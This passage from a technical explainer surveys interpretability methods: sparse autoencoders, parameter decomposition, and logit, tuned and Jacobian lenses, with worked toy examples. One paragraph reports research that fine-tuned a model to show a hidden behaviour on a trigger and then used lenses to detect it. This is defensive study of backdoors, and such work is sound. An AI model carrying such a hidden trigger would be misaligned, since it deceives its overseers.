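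The team behind LIB suspects that searching for a basis was the mistake. LIB can find no more features than the layer has dimensions, and a language model may represent many more. Apollo Research, where most of the team worked, suggested in its summary of the project that later methods should drop this limit.

### Why too many features rule out a basis

The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions partly overlap. This would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

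Every basis of a d-dimensional space has exactly d vectors. If there are more than d feature directions, at least one is a combination of the others, so the directions can't form a basis and an activation no longer determines the feature amounts.

The simplest symmetrical example has three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other in a plane:

```
D = | 1  -0.5   -0.5  |
    | 0   0.87  -0.87 |
```

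Call the columns d₁, d₂ and d₃. Their dot products with d₁ are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients never changes the result. The activation d₁, for example, has infinitely many descriptions, including these:

| Coefficients of d₁, d₂, d₃ | Number that are not zero | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
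| ⅔, −⅓, −⅓ | 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0, −1, −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A set like this, which spans the space but has more vectors than dimensions, is called overcomplete. Mathematicians also call it a frame. The J-lens vectors described later, one for each vocabulary token, are another example.

D has no inverse, but it has a pseudoinverse, which is D⁺ = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹ whenever the columns of D span the space. Multiplying an activation by D⁺ gives the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among all those that reconstruct the activation. Here DDᵀ is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so D⁺ is ⅔Dᵀ, and each coefficient is two thirds of the dot product between the activation and the matching column of D. For the activation d₁, this gives the middle row of the table.

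The pseudoinverse is a poor way to find features because it spreads an activation over all of them. If only the first feature was present, we want the coefficients (1, 0, 0), so we need a rule that prefers few nonzero coefficients. Minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values also gives (1, 0, 0) here, and is much easier than searching for the fewest nonzero coefficients.

The sparsest description of an activation doesn't always give the right features. If the first two features are both present, the activation is d₁ + d₂, which equals −d₃, so the sparsest description uses only the third feature, in a negative amount. If negative amounts are ruled out, the sparsest description is the right one, (1, 1, 0). But if all three features are present equally, the activation is zero and no rule can recover them. Superposition therefore works only if features seldom occur together in combinations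 that cancel or look like other combinations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions and a way to find the coefficients at the same time. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder reads the activation x and computes a list of feature amounts c. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

c = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d c + b

Each row of W_e is the direction one feature reads, and each column of W_d is the direction it writes. ReLU makes the amounts non-negative and sets many of them to zero. Training minimises the squared length of x − x̂ plus a multiple of the sum of the amounts. The columns of W_d are kept at length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the columns.

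For the three vectors at 120 degrees, suppose the encoder's rows equal the decoder's columns and the biases are zero. The activation d₁ gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). For d₁ + d₂, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the output has the right two features but at half their true strength. No choice of rows and biases gives the correct strengths for all three single features and all three pairs, because an encoder with one matrix and one ReLU can't solve the sparse problem in general.

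Bricken and colleagues preferred this weak encoder. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known efficient method solves every case, so they worried that stronger methods might recover features the model itself couldn't read. An SAE's encoder is similar to an MLP layer and should read features about as well as one.

An SAE's encoder row (the read direction) differs from its decoder column (the write direction) because the row has to avoid picking up other features. A good probe differs from a mean difference for the same reason. When there are more features than dimensions, no row can be orthogonal to all the other features' directions, so the encoder also needs a negative bias to cancel weak overlaps. The decoder column is the natural choice for steering, and the encoder row for detection.

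### What the 2023 dictionaries showed

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Each SAE learned a set of directions, called a dictionary, with between 512 and 131,072 features. They mostly studied a dictionary with 4,096 features. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable and that some features had specific effects that didn't match any neuron. They also found similar features in different models. Larger dictionaries showed feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one broad feature.

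They had also tried to avoid superposition by training models with very sparse neurons, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. A small example shows why. Suppose four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The neuron that responds to two situations therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

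Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

### Judging a dictionary

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. For example, if features with directions d₁ and d₂ always appear in equal amounts, a single feature along d₁ + d₂ fits the data just as well and is sparser.

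In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic activations built from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge dictionaries indirectly. They check whether the texts that activate a feature have something in common, whether a few features can predict a label (sparse probing), and whether changing features changes the output as expected. Korznikov and colleagues ran such tests on trained SAEs and on baselines whose feature directions or activation patterns they constrained to random values.

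| Test | Random baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found real features, though they don't rule out that it has. A dictionary should at least clearly beat a random one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks the tests another way, using synthetic data with known features. It compares 35 trained SAEs with three deliberately damaged ones and an "oracle" that has the true directions and amounts. A benchmark that can't separate the oracle from the damaged SAEs isn't measuring whether a dictionary is correct.

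### Can activations reveal the model's own features?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from Apollo Research, objects more generally that methods such as PCA and SAEs find features of the activations, which describe patterns in the data, while we want features of the model, which its computations use.

One of its examples is a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the features blue, red, square and circle needs two active features per object, while a dictionary with one feature for each combination needs only one. An SAE will learn the combinations because they are sparser, even though the model uses colour and shape separately.

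SAEs won't necessarily learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, the combinations would need nine active features and the separate properties only six. But sparsity would still determine which description the SAE learns, and the sparsest one isn't guaranteed to be the one that later layers use.

In another example, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. The other nine dimensions of the activation space are side effects of the calculation, but PCA or an SAE would still search them for structure. The gradient of the output with respect to the ten neurons gives the important direction, because it is the same row of weights for every input. LIB uses this kind of gradient information, though it works poorly when there are more features than dimensions.

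Several commenters replied that activations are still useful evidence despite these problems, though incomplete. We can change a feature and see whether the output changes, which helps separate patterns the model uses from patterns it only passes along. Learning that a model represents red squares is also valuable even if it uses red and square separately, because we can learn about the effect of red from the effects of red squares and red circles together.

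The Apollo side replied that the same argument would justify using the standard basis. The stored coordinates describe activations perfectly, and every feature is some combination of them, so the whole task is to find the right combinations. If we need later computations to find them, activations alone weren't enough. This seems right about what a dictionary proves, but dictionaries could still be a useful source of hypotheses. The post claims only that the approach "may" be doomed.

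### Features that don't add up to the activation

SAEs also assume that an activation is the sum of its features' directions, each multiplied by the amount of that feature. This doesn't follow from the idea that each feature has a direction and that a later layer can read the feature with a dot product.

Suppose a model represents a rabbit as (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate is smallness and the second is furriness. One later circuit stores facts about rabbits and reads along (0.6, 0.8), which returns 1. Another deals with allergies and reads furriness, which returns 0.8. Both circuits use a real feature of the model. But if we add up all three features, we get

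1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6),

which is twice the activation. We could halve all the amounts to make the sum correct, but then they would no longer equal the numbers that the circuits read.

The choice of dictionary determines which circuits look simple. Suppose there are a thousand animals and fifty attributes. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections if the dictionary consists of animals, while a circuit that reads "elephant" has fifty if the dictionary consists of attributes.

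Treating the attributes as the real units is a reasonable way to describe how this model stores elephants, since it can't represent an elephant separately from an elephant's attributes. It is less helpful for explaining a circuit that responds to one particular combination of fifty attributes, because we would need to recognise the combination. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a broader doubt about whether every mechanism in a network can be usefully described with directions that each have a specific function.

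### Features on curves

Some features don't fit on a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line.

Gurnee and colleagues computed the average activation for each value of this count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 vectors. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a line, even though a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in the count. The curve is a compromise between a single direction, which would place neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish reliably, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use far too many dimensions.

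The model uses this curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace in an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Within the subspace, replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line. The QK matrices of some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, so these heads' attention scores are high when the line is nearly full.

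A dictionary of 10 million features described the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts. Usually two or three were active at a time, and their weighted sum followed the curve closely. The three vectors at 120 degrees can cover a circle in a similar way, using three features to describe a single angle. As a point moves along the circle from d₁ to d₂, the amount of the first feature goes from one to zero and the amount of the second goes from zero to one. Halfway between them, both amounts are one.

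Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as complementary. The dictionary features helped them find the mechanism, but splitting one curve into many pieces added what they call a "complexity tax". The curve gave a simpler explanation, but it took much more of the researchers' time and required them to know which quantity to look for.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition responds to these objections by looking for parts of the weights. In VPD, the Goodfire method mentioned earlier, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

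W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads along v and writes along u, like a term of the SVD, but the directions don't have to be perpendicular and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. The parts add up to the weights, apart from a remainder Δ that training keeps small. But the features they read don't have to add up to the activation, so one part can read "rabbit" and another "furry".

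A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. For each token, a separate network estimates each part's importance from 0 to 1, and training pushes these estimates down. Training also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when unimportant parts are removed, fully or partly, in any combination. It checks some combinations at random and searches for the ones that change the output most.

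Allowing every combination makes this much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so VPD must count both as important. The rule also prevents a decomposition from having a separate part for each training example, since the parts for other examples would interfere when switched on.

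Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 parts that were in use, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts but without the remainder, and 2.94 with only the parts that had any importance for each token, which is about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

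When VPD was allowed eight times as many parts, the number it used hardly changed, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count. Transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, used more features as their dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting. VPD also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

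The parts often spanned several attention heads. One query part and one key part together produced much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing that query part sharply reduced this attention, while removing other query parts had little effect. Someone analyzing each head separately would have described this mechanism as several previous-token heads.

To test whether they could edit the model by hand, Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the token "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as ":o". They compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a low-rank matrix to add to the weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit. With 10 examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects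 than the manual edit near the emoticons but more in other text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this example because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons.

The decomposition does not fully meet its own standard, because some supposedly unimportant parts can still ruin the output together. In a search for the most damaging combination of these parts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The paper argues that complete robustness may be too much to ask, since an adversary can combine tiny amounts of interference that would never line up by chance, but it leaves open how much robustness is enough. Some parts also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the reading was positive and another when it was negative.

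It is also unclear how well VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three models. ASPD learns an SAE and a weight decomposition together, and each SAE feature switches one rank-one part on or off. It trains the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output. To score interpretability, they showed a language model four texts that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

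| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

They also removed the parts with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how concentrated the change was on that feature. In Qwen-3-8B, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated with ASPD's parts as with the same number of random parts from the same decomposition, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

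ASPD gets these results partly because it doesn't require the parts to add up to the weights, or unimportant parts to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out these requirements because including them had mixed or negative effects on the scores. ASPD also chooses its parts using features that have to reconstruct activations, so it is open to the objection that such features may describe the data rather than the model. Random dictionaries did nearly as well as trained SAEs on interpretability and editing tests, so it would be useful to compare ASPD with a version that uses random directions.

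## Linear maps from middle layers to the output vocabulary

A direction from a learned dictionary has no label, so someone has to work out what it means, usually from the texts that activate it. Methods called lenses instead describe activations using tokens from the model's vocabulary. The unembedding W_U normally turns the last layer's activation into one logit per token. A lens takes a middle layer's activation, often transforms it with another linear map, and then applies W_U to get a ranked list of tokens.

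### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies no other map. It treats the residual stream vector h at a middle layer as if it came from the last one:

softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation. This works only if a direction already has the meaning in the middle layer that it will have at the end.

In the earlier toy model, W_U has the row (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Suppose a middle layer's activation is (1, 0), and a later layer adds (−1, 1) in response. The final activation is (0, 1), so the model predicts "dog", but the logit lens at the middle layer gives "cat".

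All layers read from and write to the same residual stream, so they share one set of coordinates. But the model can represent a concept along different directions at different layers. For example, the middle layers can represent "dog" along the direction that W_U maps to "cat", as long as some later layer converts it to the direction that W_U maps to "dog".

The logit lens often works anyway, especially in late layers, because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises 2023 tests by Belrose and colleagues, who found that the lens favoured some tokens over others, was unreliable in early layers, and failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

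### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to correct for changes between layers. It multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a constant vector b before unembedding:

softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)).

Each layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. In the example above, training could produce an A that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the lens would correctly predict "dog".

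*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the tuned lens's better predictions as a sign that factual information often appears much earlier in a network than the logit lens suggests. But a lens can predict the output well without revealing much about the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the matrix A was effectively the identity, and without the bias b the tuned lens gave nearly the same results as the logit lens. Its advantage in those layers therefore came from b, which is the same for every text.

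The tuned lens had a different problem in later layers. Because it was trained to predict the answer, it showed what an activation would lead to instead of what the activation currently represented. For example, completing "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" requires identifying the planet as Mars and recalling that Mars is red. From 38% of the way through the model onward, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, and "Mars" was lower in the list or absent.

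### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to show these intermediate steps. Instead of fitting a map to the model's predictions, they measure how small changes in an activation affect the last layer. If h(t) is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's activation at position t′, the lens uses the matrix

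J = the average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

where t′ is either t or a later position. As in LIB, each derivative is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with J:

softmax(W_U norm(Jh)).

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. In the cat and dog example, if the later layer rotates every activation by 90 degrees, J is that rotation matrix, and the J-lens outputs "dog".

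The average covers positions within each of 1,000 texts, which are 128 tokens long and sampled from material like the model's training data. Computing J takes one backward pass per dimension for each text, but this is only done once per model. Far fewer texts may be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens made from 10 texts beat the logit and tuned lenses.

Including later positions matters because models often compute information at an earlier position than the one where they use it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model may retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", although it is unlikely to be the next word there. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, points out that a J-lens limited to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

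Because each layer adds to the residual stream, J is the identity matrix plus a term for what the later layers do. The shared identity term can make unrelated lenses look similar. According to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, lens vectors from a randomly initialised model had a cosine similarity of 0.509 with those from the trained model. Without the part that comes from the identity, the similarity was 0.008.

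### Why the average matters

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents "Mars" and the second represents "red". A later layer recalls the planet's colour by adding 2 ReLU(m − ½) to the second coordinate, where m is the first. If m is 1, it adds 1, and if m is 0, it adds nothing. Suppose also that m is 1 in 1% of contexts and 0 in the rest. Four ways of reading the activation (1, 0) then give:

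| Method | "Mars" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 |
| Least-squares fit to the final activation | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative in this context only | 1 | 2 |
| Derivative averaged over all contexts | 1 | 0.02 |

The least-squares fit includes "red" at full strength because Mars and red always occur together in the final activation. The derivative in this context ranks "red" even higher because the later layer is turning Mars into red. But in most contexts a slight increase in m doesn't activate the ReLU, so averaging the derivative over contexts almost removes "red" and leaves "Mars". The logit lens also works here, but only because these directions keep their meaning in later layers.

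*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem to relate the two approaches. If activations are Gaussian, the average derivative equals the slope of the least-squares fit. The paper therefore describes the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear readout of future activations, and treats any difference between the two as a bias. But in the Mars example, this difference keeps the intermediate step visible. It exists because m is usually zero and occasionally one, so its distribution is far from Gaussian.

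Averaging can also hide effects that depend on context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the length of Jv, for a direction v of length one, is the product of three numbers:

- the average size of the effect of a small change along v
- how consistent the effect is across later token positions
- how consistent it is across contexts.

If a change along v moves the final activation by (1, 0) in half of all contexts and by (−1, 0) in the other half, the average is zero, and the J-lens misses v even though it affects the final activation in every context. If the two effects are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (½, ½), and the lens ranks "cat" and "dog" equally, although v never affects them equally in any one context. Ostrow and colleagues found a similar mismatch in four open models, where the singular values of the average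 Jacobians were quite different from those of the individual Jacobians.

None of the three numbers depends on how much activations vary along v, so the J-lens can pick out directions with very little variance. Some of the J-lens's information may come from changes that real texts don't produce. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) treats activations as lying on a curved surface and splits each derivative into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The paper's hypothesis was that the part along the surface would explain most of the J-lens's success, but much of it came from the perpendicular part.

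### How the three lenses compare

| Lens | Map before unembedding | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | none | directions keep their meaning until the last layer | early layers, and some whole models |
| Tuned | a matrix and a constant, trained on the final output | whatever predicts the output describes the activation | names the answer instead of the steps towards it |
| Jacobian | the average derivative | small changes have similar effects in most contexts | early layers, and concepts without a single token |

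Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was small for questions like the one about Mars, but large for arithmetic and for prompts in other languages. The tuned lens performed worst overall.

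The lenses rank differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens, which is trained for this task, is best at every layer, and the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at most layers. A lens's accuracy at predicting the output is therefore a poor guide to how well it shows intermediate steps.

The J-lens can name only concepts that have their own token. A model may represent "prompt injection" as one concept, but the lens can show only "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. The lens is also useful only in some layers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts at roughly 38–92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens produces noisy lists before that range and mostly shows the next token after it.

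At least part of the noise in early layers comes from the method itself. *R-Lens* introduces a version that treats some nonlinear factors, such as the divisor in normalisation, as constants when it computes derivatives, which stops errors from building up over many layers. On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, and the J-lens found it only at layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens directions for such concepts lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions, so these early readings were not just accidental associations. In the smallest models, the R-lens did not find the right concept more often than the J-lens.

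Details of the fitting can matter a great deal. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the lens initially performed worse than its baseline in all 11 layers. When only the largest 1% of the entries in J were kept, the lens did better than the baseline in 7 layers, but it was mostly predicting commas and spaces, and the entries kept came from two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions. Leaving out the first positions of each text improved the rankings in early layers by up to 20 times. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published J-lens code skips the first 16 positions because their activations are unusual.

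Lenses can also label directions that come from weights. Projecting an early layer's singular vectors directly through W_U often gives meaningless word lists, but a lens can account for the layers in between. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to show a hidden behavior when a prompt contained a trigger. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights, took the main singular directions of the difference, and decoded them with several lenses.

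The J-lens improved the typical rank of words naming the hidden behaviour in 10 of 12 settings, but it also raised the rank of the same unrelated words in many layers. Another variant, the J++-lens, averages derivatives separately for eight groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent results. It beat direct projection through W_U in all 12 settings and put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of them.

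### The J-space

Before normalisation, the J-lens logit for token k is the dot product of h with row k of W_U J. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors form an overcomplete set, and we again need a rule for choosing among the many ways to write an activation as a combination of them.

The J-space is the set of all points that can be reached by combining only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. Despite its name, it is not a subspace. For example, if we use the three unit vectors at 120 degrees from the previous section and allow only one at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. A subspace would also contain the sum of the first two vectors, which lies on none of these rays.

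The size of the J-space depends heavily on how many vectors we can combine. If we allow two at a time in this example, the J-space becomes the whole plane. A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so combinations of 25 vectors reach only a small part of it. Gurnee and colleagues use an approximate search called gradient pursuit to find a combination close to a given activation, which they call the activation's J-space component. The J-space component accounted for no more than 10% of the activations' total variance in any layer.

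A J-lens vector is a row used to read activations, but Gurnee and colleagues also add these vectors to activations to steer the model. A good reading direction can be a poor steering direction, as we saw with probes. We have some reason to expect J-lens vectors to work for both, because each one is an average gradient. Ignoring the final normalisation, a small step along the vector increases the token's logit more, on average, than a step of the same length in any other direction. Which direction is best depends on how we measure length, and a larger step may have other effects.

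### Swapping two concepts

To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another. They place the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V and calculate

c = V⁺h,

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse. Since V has only two columns, c contains the two amounts whose combination comes closest to h. They swap the two entries to get c′ and change the activation to

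h + V(c′ − c).

For example, let the vector for "soccer" be (1, 0, 0), the vector for "rugby" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation be (2, 0, 5). The pseudoinverse gives the amounts 2 and 0, so the activation contains soccer but no rugby. Ordinary dot products would give 2 and 1.2, wrongly suggesting some rugby, because the two vectors overlap. Swapping the amounts gives

(2, 0, 5) − 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 5).

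The third coordinate doesn't change because it is perpendicular to both vectors.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the model's choice with an item outside its ten most likely answers. When they used pure J-lens vectors for the swap, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

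They then tested whether the model's own representation of a concept has its effect through the J-space. For each concept, they gave the model the prompt "Tell me about [concept]", recorded the activation just before it answered, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. They repeated the swaps with each part, always changing the activation by the same amount.

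| Vectors used for the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

The remainder's small effect also seemed to depend on the J-space. Stopping later layers from changing the relevant J-lens amounts reduced the effect to zero.

The difference between the swaps is more informative than the 6–7% figure. The best 16 of 50,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions capture about 5% of an unrelated vector's squared length. This is only a rough guide because the width of Sonnet 4.5's residual stream isn't public, but it shows that a small share could arise largely by chance. Chance wouldn't explain why swapping the J-space component was so much more effective than swapping the remainder.

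The experiment is also somewhat circular, because J-lens vectors by construction point in directions that tend to make the model produce particular tokens, and the experiment measures whether the model produces those tokens.

Swapping an intermediate concept is a better test. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model needs to identify France before it can answer "Paris". If we replace France's J-lens vector with another country's, the model should name that country's capital, even though neither vector was chosen to promote a city. Gurnee and colleagues found that such swaps often changed the answer as expected, and more often with J-lens vectors than with those from the other two lenses.

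Such swaps could still work just because the vectors for France and Paris are similar. The reviewer considers this unlikely, because in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers swapping the countries worked much better than swapping the capitals. But in the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the evidence there is less clear.

### Is the residual stream linear?

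Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the residual stream is additive but not linear in any sense that supports lenses and steering vectors. Researchers sometimes justify these tools by saying that the stream is linear.

Because the stream is a sum, adding v at a middle layer changes the final activation by v plus any resulting changes in the later layers' outputs. Those outputs change because the later layers take the changed activation as input, so the total effect can depend on the activation before v was added. Suppose the stream is a single number x, and a later layer adds 3 ReLU(x − 1). Adding 1 to x raises the final value from 0 to 1 if x starts at 0, but from 1 to 5 if x starts at 1.

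Hewitt also points out that we can describe a network without residual connections the same way. Its final activation is a sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of one for the last layer and zero for the others. Such a sum exists for any network, so it can't explain why lenses work.

Parts of a transformer have useful linear structure, such as the low-rank matrices of attention heads. In GPT-2, which normalises each layer's input rather than its output, an MLP's output is exactly a weighted sum of the columns of W_out, plus a bias. Hewitt says that normalisation prevents this, which is true of models that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. These facts help us analyse single components, but not predict how a change will pass through twenty layers.

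Hewitt accepts that the logits are linear in the final normalised activation and that adding vectors to earlier activations often works in practice. Functions that use the residual stream additively may be easier to learn during training. But that possibility is a reason to test each method, and Hewitt asks researchers to judge lenses by their results instead of appealing to the architecture.

### Does the architecture require linear features?

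Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue almost the opposite in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They say linear methods succeed because the unembedding and the OV matrices are linear, so any feature that passes through them must occupy the same subspace in every context.

Their theorem applies to features that are "linearly decodable". For the unembedding, this means that some fixed weighted sum of the logits gives the feature's value in every context. If the weights are φ and the activation is h, then

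φᵀW_U h = wᵀh, where w = W_Uᵀφ.

If the feature has the same value in two contexts, wᵀh must be the same in both, so the two activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

The algebra is correct, but the theorem assumes that a feature has a fixed linear readout and concludes that it has a fixed reading direction, which is the same thing. It doesn't show that any particular feature has such a readout. When the interface is the unembedding, the theorem also concerns only the last layer, where Hewitt already accepts linearity, so it can't justify applying W_U to a middle layer.

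The theorem also doesn't determine which vector to add to an activation to write the feature. If w is (1, 0), the activations (1, 5) and (1, −3) have the same feature value but point in very different directions. Adding either (1, 0) or (1, 7) to an activation raises its feature value by 1.

Saurez and colleagues also replaced the linear unembedding of a small transformer with an MLP and trained the model to divide numbers modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the MLP's inputs reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier models with linear outputs had done, and linear probes then worked. This is evidence that a linear output encourages linear structure, at least in the activations just before it.

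They tested larger models by using a word's own activation as the direction for a concept. The direction for "France", for example, should match "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, this method identified the right country out of five 83% of the time and the right kind of animal out of six 84% of the time, without any training. These results are for the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads on each task, so they overstate what a typical head can do. In GPT-2 Small, the best heads scored 38% and 25%, compared with 20% and 17% for random guessing. Both models have linear OV matrices and unembeddings, so the architecture alone can't explain why the method works much better in Llama.

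### An exact linear map for one input

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to replace a whole language model's computation on a given text with a linear one that uses one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the final activation almost exactly.

The method builds on the idea of holding attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, and extends it to MLPs. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1:

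Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x).

At x = 1, the factor is about 0.73, so Swish returns 0.73. If we freeze the factor, the function becomes multiplication by 0.73, which is linear and gives the right answer at x = 1. At x = 2, the frozen version gives 1.46, but the real function gives 1.76. Golden freezes every such factor in the model at its value for the chosen text, then takes derivatives to calculate the matrices.

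Multiplying the input by the ordinary derivative of Swish doesn't reproduce the output. At x = 1 the derivative is about 0.93, so the product is 0.93, but the output is 0.73. The derivative measures how the output responds to a small change in the input, whereas the frozen factor is the number that multiplies the current input to give the current output.

The first version of the paper reported a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ and covered models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used more precise arithmetic to reach errors below 10⁻¹³ in models up to Qwen 3 14B. It also calls the models "pointwise" linear instead of "locally" linear, because the matrices are accurate only for the exact text used to compute them.

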